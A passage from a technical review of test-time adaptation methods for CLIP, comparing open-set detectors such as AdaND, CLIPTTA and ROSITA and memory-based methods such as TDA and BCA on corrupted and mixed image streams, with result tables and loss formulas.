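The paper's text specifies ten optimisation steps, which take about 1,140 test images because one entry in nine is injected noise. The published pseudocode would instead switch to the layer at the tenth image, before the layer has had any training.

AdaND needs little extra computation because no gradient passes through CLIP. On ImageNet, it takes 0.127 seconds per image, compared with 0.113 for frozen CLIP and 0.322 for TPT. It uses 3.83 GiB of memory, compared with 3.80 for frozen CLIP and 21.23 for TPT. In batches of 128, AdaND takes less than half as long per image as Tent. Its queue holds vectors and labels, so it doesn't have to store users' images.

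### Results on CLIP

AdaND beats thresholded CLIP on 43 of the 44 pairs of known and unknown datasets. The table shows results for CLIP and then for AdaND, in per cent. The first four rows are averages over four unknown sources, and the last two are single pairs.

| Known classes | Acc_S | Acc_N | Acc_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.64 → 89.32 | 91.07 → 97.79 | 86.47 → 93.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.48 → 63.88 | 84.66 → 81.99 | 60.61 → 70.19 |
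| ImageNet | 53.38 → 62.24 | 82.38 → 88.67 | 64.77 → 73.09 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.60 → 71.13 | 86.31 → 92.28 | 71.81 → 80.25 |
| ImageNet-R with Texture | 60.91 → 70.44 | 77.05 → 81.43 | 68.04 → 75.54 |
| CIFAR-100 with Places | 45.36 → 63.50 | 64.52 → 44.21 | 53.27 → 52.13 |

Both columns use the same classifier, so the whole rise in Acc_S comes from rejecting fewer of the known images that CLIP would have classified correctly. Acc_N also rises on most datasets, which a more lenient threshold alone couldn't achieve.

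On ImageNet, the average AUC rises from 90.77% with the MCM score to 95.58% with AdaND. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the share of unknown images accepted falls from 42.74% to 16.00%. NegLabel, a detector that compares images with extra words from a large text corpus, accepts 25.40%. AdaND has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the test stream, but it needs no outside data.

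AdaND also keeps its lead under mild corruption. With all 15 corruption types at the lowest severity, it raises Acc_H from 83.96% to 89.84% on CIFAR-10-C, from 55.49% to 70.18% on CIFAR-100-C and from 57.91% to 67.55% on ImageNet-C.

### What the injected noise does

The adaptive threshold always splits the scores into two groups, so a detector without injected noise does badly on a stream with no unknown images. The table gives accuracy on such a stream from ImageNet, and Acc_H on the usual streams, where half the images are unknown.

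| Version | No unknown images | Half unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded CLIP | 47.68 | 64.77 |
| Thresholded CLIP with injected noise | 50.07 | 64.95 |
| Linear layer without injected noise | 37.54 | 73.00 |
| Linear layer with injected noise (AdaND) | 63.96 | 73.09 |

Noise images help the rule place its threshold because their scores form a real second group. Suppose four known images score 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. With no noise present, the rule cuts between 0.70 and 0.90 and rejects two of them. If a noise image scoring 0.05 is added, the variances within the two groups sum to 0.075 at the old cut but only 0.032 at a cut just above the noise. The rule therefore lowers the threshold and accepts all four known images.

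AdaND scores 63.96%, close to the 66.7% that CLIP scores on ImageNet without a detector. Results on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same whether the noise was uniform, salt-and-pepper or Poisson.

But with a lower threshold, the layer also accepts unknown images that resemble known ones. On ImageNet mixed with NINCO, the harder set of unknown classes, the layer rejects 77.99% of unknown images without injected noise and only 55.70% with it, compared with 71.90% for frozen CLIP.

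The same effect explains much of AdaND's one loss, on CIFAR-100 with Places. Without injected noise, the layer rejects an average of 90.42% of unknown images across the four CIFAR-100 sources. Even if it rejected every image from the other three sources, it would have to reject at least 61.7% of the Places images to reach that average, compared with 44.21% when noise is injected. A user who knows that unknown images will always be present and will look like the known ones may do better without the noise.

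### How a detector can outperform its own labels

AdaND trains a layer on CLIP's decisions about which images are unknown, and the layer then makes those decisions more accurately than CLIP. This is probably because the layer receives the whole image vector and can learn where the unknown images lie, while the MCM score that labels its training data reduces each image to one number.

A linear layer trained on CLIP's labels can correct scattered errors in them. Suppose 100 images of house numbers have almost identical vectors, and CLIP labels 98 of them unknown and two known. The layer can't tell the two apart from the rest. It minimises its loss by giving all 100 a 2% probability of being known, so it rejects them all. When house numbers are mixed into CIFAR-10, CLIP rejects 98.39% of the unknown images and AdaND rejects 99.90%.

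AdaND would probably increase CLIP's error if CLIP accepted most images from an unknown class. If CLIP labelled 70 of the 100 house numbers as known, for example, the layer would learn a 70% probability that such images are known and would probably accept all 100. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaND may fail when CLIP detects unknown classes poorly.

AdaND's good results may not extend to heavily corrupted streams. Its experiments used mild corruption, at which CLIP still rejects between 85% and 98% of unknown images on average. At the highest severity, CLIP detects them much less reliably. In the tests that *CLIPTTA* reports, frozen CLIP's detection AUC is only 67.0% when corrupted CIFAR-100 images are mixed with corrupted images of house numbers.

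The frozen labels do keep AdaND's layer from training on its own errors. The layer is usually more accurate than CLIP, and on most datasets its own decisions were better training labels. On ImageNet, however, using them lowered Acc_H from 73.09% to 41.34%, because the layer's errors became its next training labels and accumulated, much as Tent's do.

### What a frozen classifier gives up

AdaND can't classify more images from known classes correctly than frozen CLIP does. It has reached this limit on CIFAR-10, where its average Acc_S is 89.32% and *CLIPTTA* reports 89.3% for CLIP with slightly different prompts. Improving Acc_S further would require changing the classifier.

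Such a gain is possible. Tent has an Acc_S of 90.28% on CIFAR-10 when it learns only from images that truly belong to known classes, even though its detector still rejects some of them. A real system can't identify those images perfectly, but AdaND identifies them fairly well. When Cao and colleagues let Tent update on the images that AdaND accepted, Acc_S rose to 93.61%, but Acc_N fell from 97.79% to 94.30%, so Acc_H rose by less than half a point.

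Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters. For every 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images, the combination classifies 429 more known images correctly but accepts 349 more unknown ones. The test covers only CIFAR-10, where AdaND rejects nearly all the unknown images. On a dataset where unknown images are harder to detect, Tent would learn from many more of them.

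### Learning only from confident images

SoTTA, which Taesik Gong and colleagues published in 2023, keeps adapting the classifier but is more selective than Tent, storing images in a memory and learning from the most confident ones. In the version that Cao and colleagues ran on CLIP, an image must first pass the MCM detector and have a confidence of at least 0.5 to enter the memory. SoTTA updates once every 64 images, with a loss like SAR's.

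Unknown classes harm SoTTA much less than Tent. On CIFAR-10, learning from every image instead of only those that truly belong to known classes lowers Acc_H by 19.9 points for Tent but only 4.2 for SoTTA. In normal use, SoTTA scores 86.88%, slightly above CLIP's 86.47%. On CIFAR-100, it scores 7.7 points higher than CLIP.

Confidence is less reliable for telling known images from unknown ones when there are more classes. On ImageNet, SoTTA rejects 67.16% of unknown images, compared with 82.38% for CLIP, and its Acc_H is 5.3 points lower than CLIP's. Across all 11 datasets, SoTTA's Acc_H averages 66.9%, about half a point above CLIP's. Tent averages 61.3%, so most of SoTTA's advantage over Tent comes from avoiding Tent's drop below CLIP.

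OSTTA, by Jungsoo Lee and colleagues (2023), filters images by the change in the model's confidence rather than its level. It drops an image if the adapted model is less confident about it than the model was before adaptation, and minimises entropy on the rest. The idea is that updates driven by many images from known classes should also raise confidence on other images from those classes, but not on images from unknown ones.

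This assumption often fails on CLIP. *CLIPTTA* reports that OSTTA lowers the AUC from 98.5% to 60.5% when images of house numbers are mixed into CIFAR-10. Tent makes CLIP steadily more confident about the house numbers, so OSTTA's test probably keeps many of the images it should drop.

### Making use of the unknown images

UniEnt, which Zhengqing Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts each batch into two groups by fitting two Gaussian distributions to the images' scores. It then minimises entropy on the group it classifies as known and maximises entropy on the other. Correctly sorted unknown images therefore help, because they make the model less confident about similar images.

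CLIPTTA's open-set extension trains the MCM score directly. For an image with score $s_i$, it computes a weight $w_i = 1/(1+e^{-(s_i-\alpha)})$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold that it learns along with the model. An image counts as known if its weight exceeds 0.5. The extra loss is

$$L = -(\mu_{\text{known}} - \mu_{\text{unknown}})^2, \qquad \mu_{\text{known}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \mu_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)s_i}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}$$

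Minimising the loss moves the two average scores apart. The sorting is quite soft, since with $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so the two averages are 0.58 and 0.42. The loss still pushes the high score up and the low one down, but it would do the same if the high score belonged to an unknown image. The method therefore depends on CLIP ranking most images correctly at the start.

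*CLIPTTA* tests these methods with CLIP ViT-B/16, using house numbers as the unknown images for the CIFAR sets and Places for ImageNet. In the corrupted streams, known and unknown images have the same corruption at the highest severity. The table shows accuracy on known images, then AUC, in per cent. This accuracy ignores rejection, so it isn't Acc_S.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
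|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.3 / 98.5 | 68.1 / 86.8 | 66.7 / 90.1 | 60.2 / 88.0 | 35.2 / 67.0 | 24.6 / 68.6 |
| Tent | 93.0 / 42.3 | 69.1 / 36.2 | 12.4 / 49.9 | 26.9 / 50.7 | 10.6 / 43.1 | 2.1 / 48.0 |
| OSTTA | 90.9 / 60.5 | 70.9 / 43.3 | 66.9 / 84.9 | 62.7 / 53.4 | 34.5 / 36.3 | 31.2 / 75.1 |
| SoTTA | 89.5 / 98.5 | 68.9 / 88.5 | 66.7 / 89.3 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
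| UniEnt | 94.2 / 99.9 | 72.7 / 97.8 | 65.2 / 95.4 | 78.7 / 98.6 | 48.9 / 91.0 | 23.6 / 44.8 |
| CLIPTTA, open-set | 94.6 / 99.8 | 74.9 / 98.4 | 67.6 / 97.7 | 79.1 / 98.7 | 50.4 / 96.7 | 39.0 / 89.0 |

UniEnt and open-set CLIPTTA are nearly equal on CIFAR-10, with and without corruption. On ImageNet-C, UniEnt's AUC falls below chance while CLIPTTA's rises to 89.0%. CLIP's poor initial ranking may contribute to UniEnt's failure, since it would lead UniEnt to raise confidence on many unknown images. It can't be the whole reason, because the ranking is just as poor on CIFAR-100-C, where UniEnt does well.

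The extra loss improves detection and leaves classification unchanged. On ImageNet, CLIPTTA without the loss has an accuracy of 67.6% and a detection AUC of 93.5%. Adding the loss raises the AUC to 97.7%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it also cuts the share of unknown images accepted from 25.7% to 9.7%.

On nominally the same pair of datasets, ImageNet with Places, AdaND has an AUC of 94.55% and accepts 20.95% of the Places images. Frozen CLIP scores almost the same in both studies, so CLIPTTA may well be the better detector here. CLIPTTA also uses more computation, with ten updates per batch through the image encoder.

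These tests favour CLIPTTA in two ways. Every batch contains 128 known and 128 unknown images, so the loss always has two real groups to separate. On a stream of only known images, the loss could push down the scores of the difficult ones, and these balanced tests wouldn't detect that. The comparison also disables SoTTA's confidence filter by setting its threshold to one divided by the number of classes. The largest class probability can never be lower than that, so every image passes.

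### One image at a time

*Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2024) proposes ROSITA for applications where collecting a batch of 256 images would take too long, such as a camera that must classify each image immediately. Like AdaND, ROSITA uses the adaptive threshold, but it scores each image by its highest cosine similarity to the class texts.

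ROSITA learns only from images that score above the known group's average or below the unknown group's average. Suppose the known group averages 0.30, the unknown group averages 0.20, and the threshold is 0.25. An image at 0.32 is a reliable known example, and one at 0.17 is a reliable unknown example. An image at 0.27 gets a class label because it is above the threshold, but it causes no update because it is below the known group's average.

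Two banks store the vectors of reliable examples, one for each kind. When a reliable known image with vector $f$ arrives, ROSITA finds its nearest neighbours in both banks. Let $P$ be the neighbours from the known bank that share its predicted class, and $Q$ the neighbours from the unknown bank. The contrastive part of the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{z \in P} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(f,z)/\tau)}{\sum_{z' \in Q}\exp(\cos(f,z')/\tau)}$$

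ROSITA updates the normalisation layers of the image encoder and keeps the changes for later images. One loss pulls a known image towards similar images of the same predicted class in the known bank, and away from images in the unknown bank. For a reliable unknown image, this loss pulls it towards similar images in the unknown bank and away from those in the known bank. Known images also get a second loss that raises the probability of the predicted class on the image and on an altered copy.

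Sreenivas and Biswas tested it on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, with handwritten digits (MNIST) or house numbers as the unknown images. The table gives the harmonic mean of known-class and unknown-class accuracy for CLIP. The (K+1)PC method comes from the 2023 paper by Yushu Li and colleagues that also introduced the adaptive threshold.

| Method | ImageNet-C, MNIST | ImageNet-C, house numbers | ImageNet-R, MNIST | ImageNet-R, house numbers |
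|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.43 | 40.83 | 71.50 | 71.66 |
| TPT without resets | 6.19 | 7.24 | 68.25 | 69.18 |
| UniEnt | 41.53 | 41.10 | 71.73 | 71.96 |
| (K+1)PC | 42.95 | 38.50 | 81.51 | 80.39 |
| ROSITA | 48.53 | 46.32 | 83.53 | 80.75 |

ROSITA gains between 5 and 12 points over CLIP, but on ImageNet-R with house numbers it leads (K+1)PC by only 0.36 points. Digits also resemble one another and look very different from the known classes, which should make them easy to collect in a bank and push away, so scenes and textures would be a harder test.

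UniEnt works very well on balanced batches but has almost no effect here. This may be because it needs enough images to fit two distributions, although the two studies also use different datasets. Developers should therefore check that a method was tested on images arriving the way theirs will.

### Evidence from ordinary classifiers

Most work on streams with both corruption and unknown classes uses ordinary image classifiers instead of CLIP. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested SAR, OSTTA, UniEnt and SoTTA on such streams at the highest corruption severity, using a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. Some of the SAR tests used a Vision Transformer.

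They first checked how well each method's own filter separates images of known classes from those of unknown classes. They then replaced the filter with a simple entropy threshold, the same for all 15 corruption types, chosen to maximize the average of known-class and unknown-class accuracy. The table shows both accuracies, known first, for CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted house numbers.

| Method | Own filter | Entropy threshold |
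|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 85.26 / 0.00 | 70.19 / 59.79 |
| SAR | 81.94 / 8.96 | 66.08 / 78.50 |
| OSTTA | 51.98 / 52.61 | 69.43 / 65.24 |
| SoTTA | 61.39 / 68.02 | 72.98 / 43.97 |
| UniEnt | 68.50 / 77.04 | 65.22 / 89.54 |

OSTTA's filter is worse than the simple threshold on both measures. SAR's filter catches few images from unknown classes, but it wasn't designed to find them. Choosing the threshold required labels, although tuning on four held-out corruption types gave the same values as tuning on the test data.

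A method can improve accuracy on known classes and still fail completely to detect unknown ones. On an equal mix of ImageNet-C and corrupted images from ImageNet-O, whose objects are related to the known classes but not among them, OSTTA raises a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 38.3%. Its AUC for detecting unknown classes is 43.0%, which is no better than before adaptation and slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. UniEnt reaches 35.5% accuracy with an AUC of 50.1%.

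The failure also occurs without corruption. On ImageNet-R with ImageNet-O, most of the methods have an AUC near or below 50%, but SoTTA reaches 78.01%. Its accuracy on the known classes is 38.77%, about 2 points below Tent's.

Some of these findings seem to carry over to CLIP. OSTTA also detects unknown images badly with CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, and UniEnt again does well there but not on ImageNet-C. SoTTA's ranking carries over less clearly. It collapses to 3.9% accuracy with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but stays near the frozen model with CLIP on clean ImageNet.

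Normalisation layers may account for part of the difference. When the share of unknown images rises from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy falls from 29.6% to 18.4% on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. On a Vision Transformer with layer normalisation, it stays between 53.7% and 55.6%. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder also has layer normalisation, but Tent still gets much worse on it as unknown images become more common.

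Li and Shelhamer also propose a remedy that needs no filter. They replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so the model can give every class a low value. In the test with CIFAR-10-C and house numbers, this raises Tent's AUC from 70.02% to 83.01% and lowers accuracy by 0.18 points. They first had to retrain the classifier's last layer on labelled source data. CLIP has no such layer, and its similarities come from training with a softmax, so a user couldn't simply replace the softmax with yes-or-no probabilities.

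### Prototypes and a second measure of uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proposes UAPA, which extends UniEnt's approach. UAPA uses two scores to sort images into known and unknown classes. The first is the distance between the image vector from a frozen copy of the model and the nearest class. The second is an uncertainty score computed from the adapted model's logits. UAPA then minimises entropy on the images it classifies as known, maximises it on the others, and rewards varied predictions across the batch.

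It also builds an average vector, or prototype, for each class from the images it has accepted. It updates the prototypes every ten batches that contain at least one accepted image. Another loss pulls accepted images towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes rejected images away from the nearest prototype.

With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and corrupted house numbers, UAPA raises UniEnt's AUC from 92.15% to 96.18% and barely changes accuracy (84.53% against 84.34%). On CIFAR-100-C, the AUC rises from 88.07% to 93.26%. Detection is much weaker on Tiny-ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O, where UAPA's AUC is about 6 points above UniEnt's but only 67.47% with a ResNet-50 and 52.87% with a Vision Transformer. The transformer can hardly tell known images from unknown ones, since the threshold that keeps 95% of known images also keeps 95.37% of unknown ones.

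The class-distance score would transfer easily to CLIP, whose text vectors could serve as the class directions. The uncertainty score would not. For $K$ classes with logits $z_k$, it is approximately

$$U = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\log(1+e^{z_k}) + 1\right)}$$

CLIP's cosine similarities are often around 0.2 to 0.3, which gives logits of 20 to 30 after scaling. At that size, $\log(1+e^{z})$ is almost exactly $z$, so $U$ is about $1/(1+\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then doesn't reflect how far the leading class is ahead. A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a three-way tie with the same average logit would count as equally uncertain. Using UAPA on CLIP would require rescaling the logits or replacing this score.

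## Does remembering past images work better than changing weights?

Remembering past images works better than changing weights on specialised tasks. The five most accurate methods on the fine-grained datasets in TTABC all freeze CLIP and keep a record of earlier test images. On corrupted images, most memory methods improve slightly on CLIP and don't lose accuracy on noise as Tent and TPT do, but the best methods that update normalisation layers gain much more. One memory method, BCA, fails almost completely on corrupted images.

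### TDA's two caches

Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced TDA, which stores a few image vectors per class and compares each new image with them. It needs no gradients:

1. Frozen CLIP encodes the image and predicts a class. TDA computes the entropy of this prediction.
2. The positive cache has three places per class. If the predicted class has a free place, TDA stores the image vector there. If all three are taken, the new vector replaces the one with the highest entropy, provided its own entropy is lower.
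3. If the entropy lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the image is also a candidate for a negative cache, which has two places per class. TDA stores its vector with a list of the classes to which CLIP gave a probability above 0.03.
4. TDA compares the image with the stored vectors and adds the results to CLIP's logits.

In the positive cache, a stored vector $q$ adds the following amount to the logit of its class, where $f$ is the new image's vector:

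$$\alpha \exp\left(-\beta\,(1 - \cos(f, q))\right)$$

TTABC uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$. Suppose a new image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each of three stored dog images and 0.8 with each of three stored wolf images. The cache adds 3.6 to the "dog" logit and 2.2 to the "wolf" logit. The 1.4 difference is enough to overturn a 0.014 lead for "wolf" in CLIP's cosine similarities.

The negative cache is meant to record which classes an image does not belong to, because CLIP can often rule classes out even when it is unsure of the right one. The paper's text and formulas disagree about how this works. The text calls classes with a probability above 0.03 negative labels, which implies that their logits should fall, but two minus signs in the formulas cancel, so the logits rise. Raising them has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the logits of all the other classes by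 the same amount, which would fit the stated purpose of ruling classes out.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the positive cache alone raised accuracy from 59.81% to 60.82%, the negative cache alone to 60.83%, and both together to 61.35%. Karmanov and colleagues chose TDA's settings using ImageNet's validation labels and kept them for the other datasets.

TDA is also nearly as fast as CLIP. Sheng and colleagues measured 73.9 seconds per 1,000 ImageNet images for TDA, 70.5 for CLIP and 441.5 for TPT.

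### Running estimates instead of stored images

OnZeta, which Qi Qian and Juhua Hu published in 2024, stores no past images. It keeps a running estimate of how often each class has been predicted and uses it to adjust later labels. It also keeps one image-side vector per class, updates it as images arrive, and combines these vectors' predictions with those from the class texts.

However, a running count of predictions is ambiguous. If 30% of the predictions so far are "deer", the stream may contain many deer or CLIP may be overusing the label, and these two cases need opposite corrections.

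DoTA describes each class by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that it updates during the stream. The means start from CLIP's text vectors. In the simplest version of such a model, where all classes are equally common and have the same overall spread, an image goes to the class with the smallest value of

$$d_k^2 = (f - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (f - \mu_k)$$

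This measures distance relative to how much the class normally varies. An image that is 0.2 from the "dog" mean, in a direction where dogs have a standard deviation of 0.2, is one standard deviation away. If the same image is 0.1 from the "cat" mean, in a direction where cats have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is two standard deviations away, so the method picks "dog" even though the "cat" mean is closer. A cache that uses only cosine similarity can't account for this difference in variation.

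### Results by type of shift

Huang and colleagues report these average accuracies, in per cent, for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder. ECALP links test images and class texts in a graph and spreads labels between neighbours. Among the methods without a memory, TPS is the best on natural shifts and DeYO is the best on corruptions.

| Method | Natural shifts | Fine-grained tasks | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
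| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TDA | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| OnZeta | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| ECALP | 60.21 | 68.03 | 29.76 |
| DoTA | 62.53 | 65.90 | 25.81 |
| BCA | 57.56 | 63.18 | 3.93 |
| TPS (shifts class vectors) | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| DeYO (tunes normalisation layers) | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |

Huang and colleagues argue that memory helps on fine-grained tasks because their classes are often far from CLIP's training data. Altered copies of one image can't show what such a class generally looks like in the way a stream of images can. TDA improves most on satellite images, where it raises accuracy from 42.02% to 54.14%. That improvement accounts for nearly half of its average gain.

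OnZeta's lead may partly reflect how TTABC tested it. TTABC gave it seven prompt templates and averaged its predictions over five random orders of the stream. If that means combining five predictions for each image, the final prediction can use information from images that a single pass would not yet have reached. With a single template in TTA-VLM, OnZeta scores 65.75%, compared with 66.29% for TDA and 63.71% for CLIP. ECALP scores 67.95% in TTA-VLM, almost the same as in TTABC, so it is stronger evidence for memory-based methods than OnZeta.

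On natural shifts, some of the gains credited to memory probably come from augmented views. Karmanov and colleagues reported that TDA raised ViT-B/16 accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.89% to 60.11%, but it reached only 48.83% in TTABC and 49.16% in TTA-VLM. In TTA-VLM, Sheng and colleagues ran TDA on a single lightly altered copy of each image. In their tests, another memory method, DMN, scored 48.05% on ImageNet-A with a single copy and 59.48% with many views.

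### Corrupted images and BCA's failure

TDA, OnZeta and ECALP improve on CLIP for all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, including the three kinds of noise. On Gaussian noise, TDA raises accuracy from 13.25% to 15.73% and OnZeta raises it to 16.59%, but DoTA lowers it to 5.70%. Like ZERO, DoTA loses accuracy on noise and gains a lot on ImageNet-A, so augmented views may explain much of its behaviour too.

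BCA updates its description of each class and its estimate of class frequencies by Bayes' rule. Its accuracy on noisy images is between 0.12% and 0.14%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Even on brightened images, its accuracy is 23.02%, compared with 55.61% for CLIP. Huang and colleagues don't explain why.

BCA uses augmented views, but they can't be the whole reason, because ZERO also uses them and keeps 52.89% accuracy on the brightened images. The failures seem to occur mostly on long streams where CLIP is already inaccurate. On the roughly 50,000 images of ImageNet-Sketch, BCA scores 35.81% and CLIP 46.08%. On the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R with ResNet-50, BCA scores 39.54% and CLIP 56.12%. Yet BCA beats CLIP with both encoders on ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 images. This pattern would fit a build-up of errors in BCA's running estimates, but nobody has tested that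 explanation, and an implementation problem is also possible.

*CLIPTTA* is less favourable to TDA, reporting that it performs poorly on corrupted images and trails CLIPTTA by more than 15 points. This is compatible with the TTABC results, where TDA gains only 2.35 points over CLIP. CLIPTTA's open-set version beat CLIP by 19 points on CIFAR-10-C, so a method that only matched CLIP would trail it by more than 15. The gap may be much smaller on ImageNet-C. In Kang and Guo's tests on that dataset, CLIPTTA with one update per batch scored only about a point more than TDA does in TTABC.

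### How a memory goes wrong

A cache can store a confident mistake and reuse it. Suppose TDA's three "dog" slots hold images of two dogs, with entropies of 0.2 and 0.3, and a wolf that CLIP mislabelled with an entropy of 0.05. Two new dog images with entropies of 0.1 would replace the two stored dogs but not the wolf. A later wolf image with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the stored one would then get an extra 1.6 on its "dog" logit.

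The damage is limited because TDA takes its stored labels and entropies from frozen CLIP, not from its own adjusted predictions. A wolf stored as a dog can make later predictions wrong, but it can't cause TDA to store more wolves as dogs. Tent lacks this protection because it updates its weights using predictions from the model it has already changed.

The order in which images arrive has a small effect. Huang and colleagues sorted images by the entropy of CLIP's predictions and tested four memory methods on ImageNet-A and food photographs. TDA scored 49.51% on ImageNet-A when the low-entropy images came first and 48.11% when they came last. The largest difference was 1.69 points, for ECALP on the food photographs.

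Sheng and colleagues tested contaminated streams with ResNet-50 on the ten fine-grained datasets. In one test, they removed half the class names but left those classes' images in the stream. In the other, they mixed in adversarial images. The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary known-class images before and after contamination.

| Method | Unknown-class images added | Adversarial images added |
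|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 61.42 → 61.42 | 55.92 → 55.92 |
| TDA | 63.51 → 63.16 | 58.05 → 56.45 |
| OnZeta | 62.63 → 61.43 | 57.66 → 55.86 |
| BoostAdapter | 64.17 → 64.04 | 58.84 → 57.46 |
| ECALP | 64.66 → 64.36 | 58.99 → 57.54 |
| DMN, one copy per image | 62.57 → 62.47 | 57.54 → 55.60 |
| DMN, many views | 62.37 → 62.47 | 57.93 → 57.75 |
| DPE | 60.09 → 58.02 | 57.57 → 57.35 |
| DynaPrompt | 61.61 → 61.39 | 56.77 → 56.87 |

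Unknown-class images lower most methods' accuracy by less than half a point. DPE, which also tunes corrections to its class averages, loses 2.07 points, and OnZeta loses its whole advantage over CLIP. Known images probably push most of the unknown ones out of TDA's cache because CLIP is more confident about the known ones. This test measures only accuracy on known classes, so it doesn't show whether a memory helps a system reject unknown images.

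Adversarial images lower the average accuracy of five of the eight methods by more than a percentage point. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the methods store these images and build inaccurate class descriptions from them, but they didn't check what the memories contained. Much of the drop comes from satellite images, where TDA falls from 33.28% to 23.12% and the single-copy version of DMN from 35.78% to 14.83%. Without that dataset, only OnZeta and ECALP would lose more than a point on average.

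Another experiment, on prompt tuning, suggests roughly how many errors an accumulating method can tolerate. Huang and colleagues ran TPT on ImageNet-A without resets but used the true labels to select only views that CLIP classified correctly. Accuracy stayed between 58.8% and 66.7% in every block of 500 images, whereas ordinary TPT without resets fell to about 3%. When they replaced a fifth of the correct views with incorrect ones, accuracy was 56.4% or higher. When they replaced half, it fell to 1.8% by the second block.

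The selection gives TPT information about the right answer for each image, so the high scores aren't realistic. But the experiment shows that accumulation alone doesn't cause the collapse, because an accumulating method can stay stable when its evidence is reliable.

CRG (Cache, Residual, Gaussian), a 2025 method, is designed to make caches less sensitive to errors. It learns small corrections that bring its stored class averages closer to the class texts, then models each class as a Gaussian distribution. A single mislabelled image therefore has less influence than it would in a direct comparison with a few stored vectors. Neither TTABC nor TTA-VLM includes CRG, so its benefit still needs an independent test.

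Memory can also make confidence scores unreliable. With ResNet-50 on the fine-grained datasets, Sheng and colleagues found a calibration error of 5.70% for CLIP and 9.21% for TDA. ECALP, the most accurate method in that comparison, had by far the highest error, at 32.21%.

### Streams in which classes arrive in runs

A camera often records the same kind of object many times in a row. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues divided the image stream into time slots and split each class's images among them in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. As the distribution's concentration parameter gets smaller, each class goes from being spread evenly over the slots to having most of its images in a few. In the extreme case, all the images of one class arrive before the next class begins.

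Most online methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP on these streams and got worse with longer runs. They didn't collapse, but they also didn't use the fact that neighbouring images probably share a class.

StatA and MOON do use it, by classifying the images in a batch together. Suppose CLIP gives an image 55% for "husky" and 45% for "wolf", but judging by the rest of the batch, wolves are four times as common as huskies. Multiplying by these frequencies and rescaling gives "wolf" 77%. When the 50 images of each class arrive in an unbroken run, a batch of 64 contains only two or three classes, so the class frequencies are very informative.

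In the extreme case, MOON reached 71.02%, far ahead of every other method, and StatA reached 53.51%. Jiazhen Huang and Zhiming Liu, two of TTABC's lead authors, also developed MOON, so an independent test would be valuable. StatA and MOON both need a batch of images before they can classify any, whereas TDA can classify each image as it arrives.

CAMA and CDIM push predictions on corrupted images towards an even spread across classes, which is the opposite of using uneven class frequencies. On a noisy stream, a batch full of "wolf" predictions could come from a run of wolf images or from the start of a collapse, and a method that relies on the frequencies would reinforce the error if it were a collapse. Huang and colleagues don't include StatA or MOON in their ImageNet-C results, so it isn't known how well either works under heavy corruption.
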